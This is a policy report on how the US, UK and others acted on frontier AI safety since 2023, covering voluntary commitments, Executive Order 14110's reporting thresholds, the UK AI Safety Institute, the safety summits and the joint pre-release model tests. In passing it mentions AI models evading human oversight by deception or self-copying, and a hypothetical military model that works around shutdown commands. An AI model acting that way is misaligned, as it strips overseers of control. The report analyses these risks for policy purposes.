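# How governments have acted on frontier AI safety since 2023

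## Why government conduct is evidence, and what kinds there are

Frontier AI safety policy is what governments do about the dangers of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. These dangers include the help such systems could give to hackers or makers of biological weapons, and loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Since 2023 the United States, China, Britain and the European Union have between them issued orders, passed laws, founded testing institutes, signed defence contracts and held talks on the subject.

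Private companies build the leading systems today, but some writers on AI policy expect a government to take over the work, and others want one to. Both groups need to know whether a government with a clear lead in AI would use it to work on safety. No government has yet held such a lead, so we cannot observe this directly, but we can examine how governments have behaved so far, with less power over the technology and less at stake.

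In this report, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (part of SpaceX since February 2026), are companies that train frontier models. The lead-holder is the government whose AI capability is clearly ahead of every rival's. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it in advance, so lawmakers can use it to write rules that apply before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

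### What it means to spend a lead

Suppose a government is a year ahead of its nearest rival and its researchers notice something worrying in their newest model. They could delay the next round of training by three months to investigate and still be about nine months ahead. A government with a two-month lead could not do this without falling behind.

*IV. The Project*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024 after working at an AI company, describes a harder version of the choice. Aschenbrenner expects the US government to be in charge of building superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) by about 2027 or 2028. Companies may want to "spend some of our lead" on safety problems, but they would have to coordinate to do it, and competition discourages that. He imagines government officials whose tests of whether the system can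 be trusted give ambiguous results. A three-month delay would bring more confidence, but the latest intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. Aschenbrenner says he has no confidence that a government project would handle this competently, and he prefers one only because leaving the decision to startups looks worse.

The length of the lead needed is a matter of judgment. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by the political will behind them. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years for safety work, while the US government acting alone might secure one to three years. A leading company without government help would have two to nine months. US government action would therefore allow much more time for safety work than a company would have by itself, but only if the government uses the time as intended.

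Others doubt that a government should be in charge at all. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) names large technology companies, national governments, and a US-led project with allies as candidates to build advanced AI. It favours the allied project, partly because other states might fear that a purely national one would turn its AI against them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also leans towards a project led by the governments of several democracies, on the assumption that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work) might end up governing the world. But Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that Western efforts should not be merged, because a single project would concentrate power. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a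 Governance Model for AGI*, would keep development in companies, with shareholders from around the world and a government setting the rules.

The dispute has since moved well beyond specialists. In June 2026 Adam Thierer argued against state control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By November Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) was calling on the American left to nationalise the AI companies.

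Most of these positions depend on a forecast of how officials would behave, and the writers already draw on history to make it. Aschenbrenner points to early 2020, when American officials ignored the coronavirus for weeks, then shut the country down and spent trillions. He infers that the state acts late and crudely but on an enormous scale. Bostrom points to the secrecy of the wartime atomic bomb project. Neither precedent involves AI, so government conduct on AI since 2023 is a closer one, and people are already revising their views in response to it. Robert Wiblin, writing about a dispute between Anthropic and the US military, quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's jibe that everyone who used to favour government control of AI now opposes it. Wiblin reasonably rejects the charge of hypocrisy, since a person can want public authority over AI and still object to how a particular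 government uses it.

### Who is ahead in December 2026

American companies have the strongest public models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top the research institute Epoch AI's capability index, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and which of the two comes first depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra ahead on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology and law. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Fable 5.2 ahead on a different index.

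The best open-weight models are Chinese. An open-weight model's developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter it. Raschka measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the day a public closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

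Other measurements give a longer gap. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on hacking and related skills alone, where the top open-weight model is also Chinese. In the spring CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. It gave each model *i* a capability θ<sub>i</sub> and each task *j* a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and assumed that the model solves the task with probability

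p<sub>ij</sub> = σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals one half when capability and difficulty match. Fitting this to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) puts all the models on one scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro landed close to GPT-5, an OpenAI model about eight months older.

On benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the same model matched American models only two months older. Both DeepSeek and CAISI have an interest in the result, though CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public. The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. On one mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and the best American model in the comparison scored 100%, while on a private software test the scores were 44% and 78%. This is a reason to be careful with single figures such as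 the one in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), which puts the performance gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record.

So the American lead over China in public models is roughly three to eight months, though Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The American lead in hardware is much larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which could widen the gap in models later. For now, the lead in models is well short of the one to three years in Greenblatt's government plan, and companies hold it rather than the government.

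### Five kinds of evidence

Some government actions on AI are better evidence of intent than others. *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats a signal of intent as credible when backing down would hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially. The same idea helps outsiders predict a government's behaviour, because the more a government must give up to do something, the less likely it is to do it if it is indifferent to safety. On that basis, the evidence falls into five kinds, ordered below from weakest to strongest and illustrated with an invented country, Norland.

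One kind of evidence is a **statement**, such as a conference speech in which Norland's prime minister says that loss of control would be a catastrophe and that Norland will never put speed before safety. The speech shows that someone in the government knows about the problem, and critics can quote it later, but giving it requires almost nothing of the government. A voluntary commitment, which is a published promise by a company or state with no legal penalty for breaking it, is also a statement, although a precise promise with a date is more embarrassing to break than a vague one.

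**Budgets.** Norland's parliament votes 50 million crowns a year for research on keeping AI systems under human control, and 5 billion for data centres. Because money spent on one thing can't be spent on another, the two sums together give some evidence of priorities that the speech did not. But a government can fund safety research and still develop AI as fast as it can.

**Institutions.** Norland opens a testing office with eighty engineers, and developers agree to give it new models a month before they go on sale. This is pre-release testing, which means examining a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its developer makes it available. An office has expertise and staff with some reason to defend it, so it is harder to abandon than a promise in a speech. It may still have no power to delay a release, so it matters what happens when the engineers find a problem that is inconvenient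 for the minister.

**Binding duties.** A binding duty is an obligation in law or regulation that an authority can enforce. For example, a new Norland law requires any developer above a certain level of training compute to report dangerous test results within ten days, and lets a regulator fine those that don't. Imposing such a duty uses up political capital, and repealing it takes a public decision. But companies bear most of the expense, and the state shares it only if its own industry slows down as a result. If the law exempts the army and the intelligence services, it is also a poor guide to how Norland would treat a system of its own.

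**Costly conduct** is an act of restraint for which a government gives up speed, money, military use or advantage over a rival. In a hypothetical case, Norland's army uses a model that plans air defence better than its officers can. Tests show that the model sometimes works around shutdown commands, so the defence ministry withdraws it for six months, even though a hostile neighbour has just put a similar system into service. Of the kinds of conduct, this is the closest to the choice a lead-holder would face, because the government restrains itself and bears the loss.

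The order is a rule of thumb. A law that nobody enforces may be weaker evidence than a well-staffed office that companies take seriously. Heavy spending does not by itself show restraint either. If Norland spends heavily to slow its neighbour's AI programme, it has shown no restraint over its own. Governments may also have mixed motives. If the air-defence model had also been unreliable in bad weather, the ministry might have withdrawn it for that reason and mentioned safety afterwards.

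The ranking also applies to evidence of carelessness. A minister mocking AI safety in an interview is weak evidence. It would be much stronger evidence if the same minister read the test results and then ordered the army to keep using the air-defence model.

### Three limits on the inference

A government is made up of many people who often want different things. A science ministry may found a testing office while the defence ministry presses for faster deployment, and an election can replace the leaders of both. *Whether governments will control AGI is important*, a forum essay, points out that officials from many branches, including intelligence and the military, could involve themselves in AI companies informally, long before any official takeover. The officials who write public safety policy might have little say in a secret project. Bostrom recalls that only a handful of congressional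 leaders knew the atomic bomb project existed, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt's death. He also expects that the faster AI develops, the more the outcome will depend on the values and competence of the few people who happen to hold the key posts. Even a single project might not behave as one actor, since teams inside it could race each other, as *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* notes.

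Another difficulty is that companies, not states, currently lead frontier AI development. As of mid-2025, Bostrom knew of no national government that was openly running a frontier project. CSET adds that AI companies' incentives may differ from those of their home states. Governments have therefore acted mostly as regulators, funders and customers. A state that is strict with companies might be lenient with itself, while one that hesitates to burden them might be more careful with a system it owned and had to answer for. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a government project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than leaving development to private companies would. A government comes closest to acting as an owner when it buys AI for its own use, above all for its armed forces, because it then decides what risks to accept in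 its own operations. Military purchases therefore deserve more weight as evidence than their share of public debate suggests.

Finally, all the government conduct on record took place in a fairly close race, and governments might behave differently with a secure lead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that national projects would feel more pressure to hurry than an allied project with a clearer lead over its adversaries. If that is right, a government that cuts corners today might slow down once it was far ahead. Formal models of racing explore this possibility in more detail. But the government might also use its lead to pull further ahead. A lead on a benchmark is also not necessarily secure, so a government that appears to be a year ahead might still rush. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the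 US government's testing institute, argued that developers should pause further progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. He argued that otherwise China could steal a superintelligent system midway through its development, and the developers could then no longer risk slowing down even if they saw it going wrong.

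## The United States, 2023 to 2024: company pledges and reporting duties

In July 2023, President Joe Biden's administration announced that seven companies had accepted a common set of voluntary commitments on AI safety. About a hundred days later, Biden signed an executive order, which is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. The order introduced a binding but narrow disclosure requirement.

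### The White House commitments

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names the first signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. xAI did not sign in any of the three rounds.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text of the eight commitments. The companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find flaws, with help from outside experts. This testing was to pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, bias, and models' ability to copy themselves. The companies also promised to share information about dangers with one another and with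 governments, and to guard the weights (trained parameters) of unreleased models against hackers and disloyal staff. The other commitments were to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-made sound and images, publish reports on what models can and can't do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. No commitment obliged a company to hold back a model that did badly in its tests.

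The commitments that concerned particular models covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and everything else already on the market. In a comment for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, Tim Fist pointed out that this left out every model no more powerful than GPT-4. A company slightly behind the leaders could therefore release a model as capable as theirs without breaking its commitments. For the companies that signed in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best, which closed most of that gap.

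After a year, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found that companies had kept their commitments unevenly. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, said that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Several paid outsiders to report software bugs but not ways of getting a model to misbehave. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments specifically mention this. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

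A year later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) published a more systematic review, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 signatories had met each one by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on about three-quarters of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September.

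The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, averaging about 17%, with eleven of the 16 at zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds.) Stolen weights could end a country's lead in AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only those two had tested for every kind of risk on the list.

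The scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company that had excellent security but didn't disclose it would have scored zero. The scores also don't show whether the pledges changed companies' behaviour. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories did better because their practices already fitted the commitments. The White House had set up no way to check whether companies kept their promises, which left that work to journalists and academics.

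These pledges took the government little effort to request and did not require the industry to slow down. To its credit, the White House presented them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covers jobs, civil rights, privacy and competition, but the main duties on frontier developers are in section 4.2. Their legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Presidents have used it to put military orders ahead of civilian ones and to speed up the making of masks and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic.

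Biden used a milder part of the Act, its power to demand information. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, identifies this power as section 705, which allows the president to collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department had mostly used it for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence, and had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

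The order gave the department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intention to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". It defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be altered to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples: helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The last example made a form of loss of control part of the legal definition. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from using its dangerous abilities.

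Companies had to report on:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they protected them;
- how the models had performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make them safer.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency, was to produce guidance on such tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real events, and self-replication. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

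To settle which models and clusters counted, the order set numerical thresholds, to apply until the Commerce Department defined its own:

- for models in general, more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute;
- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code, more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations;
- for clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, if the machines were in one data centre and exchanged data at over 100 gigabits a second.

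The order required developers only to disclose information. They did not need permission to train or release a model, and even an alarming test result did not trigger a delay. Before NIST's guidance, the order did not require companies to run the listed tests, so a company that had never checked whether its model could copy itself had no result to report. The order may have stopped at disclosure partly because the president lacked the power to do more. LawAI concluded that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need a new law, and Congress had not passed one.

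The order's reporting duty for models applied to companies, so its wording did not cover a model that a government laboratory trained for itself. The order also excluded AI used as a component of national security systems from NIST's red-teaming guidance, and the administration covered military and intelligence uses in a separate memorandum in October 2024. The order is therefore a poor guide to how the same officials would have treated a frontier model of their own.

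### What the thresholds meant in practice

The thresholds for models and clusters fit together. If a training run needs *C* operations, and the cluster can perform at most *R* operations a second and achieves a fraction *u* of that maximum, the run takes

*t* = *C* / (*R* × *u*) seconds.

A cluster running at 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum because chips sit idle until data arrives. At 40% utilisation, the same run would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The cluster threshold therefore covered clusters that could produce a reportable model in roughly a month.

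A cluster a tenth as fast would have been exempt from the cluster rule. At 40% utilisation it could still have reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 290 days, and its owner would then have had to report the model but not the cluster. The threshold for biological models was much lower, at 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The large cluster could perform that many in 1,000 seconds at full speed, or in about 42 minutes at 40% utilisation, so an organisation with far more modest equipment could cross the threshold.

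### What the administration carried out

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90 days ran out, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that the government had used the Act to "compel" developers to report information, "especially AI safety test results". The department had also drafted a rule that would require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models on their computers.

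Little else about the survey became public. The law generally keeps such answers confidential, which protects trade secrets but also prevents outsiders from learning what companies reported and whether any official acted on it. As a result, outsiders could not tell whether the government had received no alarming test results or had received some and done nothing.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the survey permanent (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, a company would notify the department of any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or any large cluster, that it planned for the next six months. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After a report, a company with nothing new to declare would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The machines in a large cluster would no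 longer have to be in one data centre, but they would have to be linked at more than 300 gigabits a second. Biological models would have a separate survey.

Under this system the government would normally have heard about a large training run before it began, but not always. A company that filed its notice on 15 April and decided the next day to start training in May would not have had to report the run until 15 July. At the speeds worked out above, it could have finished training by early June. Few companies would plan such an expensive run at two weeks' notice, but the example shows how little time quarterly reporting might leave for anyone to react.

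The department never made the rule final.

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) inside NIST in November 2023 to write guidance and test models. SiliconANGLE's *US AI Safety Institute will have access to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2024) credits the executive order with creating it, although the relevant parts of the order only assign work to NIST and don't name an institute. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for the 2024 financial year, whereas in 2023 the National Science Foundation had announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes, according to the White House. The difference suggests that testing frontier models was a small budget item, but it is weak evidence about priorities because a new office can't spend a large budget at once.

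The US AISI published its first draft guidance in July 2024. On 29 August it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The agreements also provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the institute carried out some tests with its British counterpart later that year. Pre-release testing by the American government began with these agreements, but it depended on the companies' consent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the agreements were not legally binding, and the institute could warn a company about a model but could not stop its release.

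### Critics of the order and the replies

Critics attacked the order's cost, its use of computing power as a measure of danger, and its legal basis.

Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, argued that detailed disclosures would require specialist staff and could delay new products. She compared the requirements to tying one's shoelaces together at the start of an arms race, although she acknowledged that no specific cost figures were readily available. When the Commerce Department proposed the rule, it estimated that all new respondents together would need 5,000 hours a year to comply. It expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them large. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the expense would be small for a company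 that can afford a training run above the threshold. Delay also seems unlikely, since nothing in the proposed rule required a developer to wait for an answer before releasing a model.

However, the low burden makes the order weaker evidence of caution. The department wrote in the same proposal that the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the reporting duty for models applied almost entirely to ones that did not exist yet.

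Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The main problem is that compute measures what goes into a model, while the danger depends on what the model can do. The government implicitly conceded this in the order by setting the biological threshold a thousand times lower than the general one. If better methods let developers get the same abilities from fewer operations, a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models. It will also catch some large models that are harmless.

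The thresholds could give the government advance notice, which a rule based on abilities alone could not. The order also told the Commerce Department to update the numbers regularly, and the department asked for comments on them when it proposed its rule. Compute is a reasonably good basis for deciding whom to question, if someone keeps the figure up to date. It would have been a much worse basis for banning models, but the order did not ban any.

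The legal dispute was more serious. Mehra argued that the Defense Production Act exists to secure supplies the country needs for its defence, and that AI was not in short supply. Section 705 lets the president demand information to carry out the Act, so in her view it could not justify requiring reports whose real purpose was to prepare future regulation. She thought courts might also apply the "major questions doctrine", under which judges hesitate to read a sweeping power into a law unless Congress clearly granted it. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* likewise warned that stretching the Act could endanger its use in real crises.

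Mehra's case rests partly on passages about fraud, discrimination and the labelling of AI content, which come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle. Section 4.2, which created the reporting duty, refers to national defence and critical infrastructure, and the tests it lists concern matters such as biological weapons and software exploits. Mehra accepted that a president could probably require AI companies to disclose security weaknesses if the order were framed around threats from foreign adversaries. She therefore disagreed with the administration partly over how it had justified the duty.

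LawAI considered the objections that critics had raised publicly by mid-2024 legally dubious, including the claim that the Act covers production and not restriction. It still found the order unusual because its survey was to continue indefinitely in peacetime, whereas earlier surveys had recorded the state of an industry at one moment. No one had sued by then, so the courts had not settled the question. The order looks mild compared with the Pentagon's threat in 2026 to use the Act's much stronger power to compel companies to supply the government, a contrast Rozenshtein (2026) draws in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*.

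The Commerce Department justified the reporting duty by arguing that the armed forces would come to depend on these models, so it needed to know which companies were building them, whether they were reliable, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. It also wrote that the reports would help it decide whether to "stimulate development" of such models. The department may have emphasised these points because its legal authority required it to tie everything to defence production. Even so, a government could have used the same information to slow a dangerous project or speed up a useful one, and the order left that choice to whoever held office.

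The reporting duty also depended on who was president, because a president can withdraw an executive order with a signature. The White House had promised in July 2023 to pursue bipartisan legislation, but by January 2025, according to Mehra, Congress had considered more than 120 AI bills and passed only a handful, which mostly promoted research and development. Donald Trump withdrew the order on his first day back in office. The companies' voluntary commitments remained in place, as Wang and colleagues note.

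## Britain, 2023 to 2024: a testing institute and the first safety summits

While the Biden administration was demanding reports from developers, the British government set out to examine frontier models itself. It hired researchers, asked companies for early access to their models, and put off legislation until it understood the technology better. It also invited other governments, including China's, to the first international summit on AI safety.

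### From taskforce to institute

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on AI in April 2023. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers modelled it on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce and gave it an initial £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired it and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

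When Hogarth arrived in June, the responsible department had about 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, according to the taskforce's first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Eleven weeks later, the taskforce's researchers had over 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI. Hogarth argued that a neutral body had to test the models, because otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework". His advisory board included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

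In November 2023 the government turned the research team into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four areas for its early tests:

- abilities that criminals or terrorists could misuse, such as hacking or help with biological and chemical weapons;
- harm to society, including manipulation and bias;
- the strength of a system's safeguards;
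- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to attempts to intervene.

The government also specified that the institute was "not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would have no responsibility for release decisions.

The £100 million was a large sum for the time, and far more than the US AISI's $10 million. The British government promised to continue its taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until 2030, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. However, the taskforce had also been looking for uses of AI in public services and trying to strengthen the British AI industry, so the £100 million was not purely a safety budget. The government also hoped the institute would make Britain a global centre for safety research and encourage people to adopt AI. Most of the leading developers were American, so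 Britain had no lead of its own to lose by testing their models carefully.

### The Bletchley summit

The government launched the institute at a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

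The countries agreed to study these risks together and to develop their own policies, which could differ by country. They accepted no limit on what they or their companies could build. The declaration is therefore a statement, the weakest kind of evidence, although it is notable that the American and Chinese governments both signed a warning about catastrophe. The summit also commissioned an international scientific report on the risks, with Bengio as chair and the AISI as secretariat.

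On the second day, a smaller group met without China to discuss testing. It consisted of ten countries, the EU and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), participants agreed that frontier models should be tested for dangerous abilities before and after deployment. Governments also recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring external testing of models "developed within their countries". This wording is important because most of the models were American. The statement did not commit any company to giving the AISI a particular model by a particular date.

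### Staff, tools and access

By February 2024 the AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. In the progress report *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) announced that Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, would become a research director. Jade Leung had already joined from OpenAI. Hogarth's main measure of progress was the staff's combined years of frontier experience, which had risen from 150 to 168 since November. The institute was also working with 22 outside organisations, so it didn't have to build every test itself.

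In May the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* announced an office in San Francisco, near the leading developers, and the institute's first published test results, which covered models that were already public. The institute had also released Inspect, its open-source software for writing and running tests of AI models. The US AISI later used Inspect's framework to build agents for its own hacking tests.

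Getting models before their release was harder. In 2023, according to Time, Sunak persuaded the heads of leading AI companies to give his government early access to their latest models. But in late April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed to do so had not yet provided it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that month that companies could not go through a separate process in every country, and that Meta dealt mainly with the US AISI. The British institute declined to name the models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, so outsiders had little means of checking how much access it had.

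Access improved in June 2024, when the AISI tested a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with the US AISI. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the release, argues that this access was probably shallow. Google DeepMind had let some outside testers turn its safety filters down or off, and Anthropic had not mentioned offering anything similar. This matters because if a model refuses to answer a question about weapons, a tester who can't remove the refusal may not find out whether the model can answer it, and users might later find a way round the refusal.

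### The Seoul summit and the companies' promises

South Korea and Britain held a second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government, leaders of ten countries and the EU backed cooperation between safety researchers. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further than the Bletchley Declaration by describing particular AI abilities that could pose severe risks. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, these included meaningfully helping terrorists or other non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight through deception or self-replication. The ministers agreed to work on shared thresholds for such risks before the next summit, in France. China attended the talks but did not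 sign.

The companies' promises were more specific. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose text AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well as xAI, which had not signed the White House commitments. Zhipu.ai signed from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to:

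- assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced;
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds and what it would do if a model reached them;
- publish all this in a safety framework before the summit in France.

The companies promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. This was an advance on the White House commitments, which had contained no such promise.

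The companies would apply the promise themselves, however. Suppose a company decides not to release any model that gives a biology student substantial help in making a dangerous virus. Its tests suggest that a new model can do this, so its engineers add a filter and conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company can then release the model without breaking its word, because it set the threshold, chose the tests and judged the filter itself. The signatories were to take advice on thresholds from governments "as appropriate", but no government had a veto. Bengio welcomed the commitments in the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, but said that regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

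### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In November and December 2024 the British and American institutes published the results of their first joint pre-release tests. The tests covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Later models are far more capable, so these results are now mainly useful as a record of what government testers could do at the time.

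Each institute ran its own tests and gave its findings to the developer before the model's release. For hacking and programming tasks, the testers ran the model as an agent. They sent it a description of the task and a list of tools, and it generated a command. Their software ran the command on an isolated computer and returned the result to the model, which then generated the next command. This continued until the model finished the task or ran out of steps. In a hacking task, the agent usually had to find a string of characters hidden in a target system.

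The model had ten attempts at each hacking task, and the testers counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model with a one-in-ten chance on each attempt would therefore solve a task with probability

1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.65.

This is a reasonable way to measure danger, since a real attacker could also keep trying.

The table compares each new model with the best older model the institutes tested alongside it. The figures come from the summaries in US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

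| Test | New Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking at "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The British institute defined an apprentice as someone with one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. Claude's lead at that level was tiny. As US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain in their technical report on Claude, there were only 14 such tasks, so 36% against 29% means five tasks against four. The institutes calculated the standard error, a measure of how much a score might vary with a different sample of tasks, as

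SE = *s* / √*N*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *N* is the number of tasks. With five successes in 14 tasks, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, nearly twice the difference between the two models.

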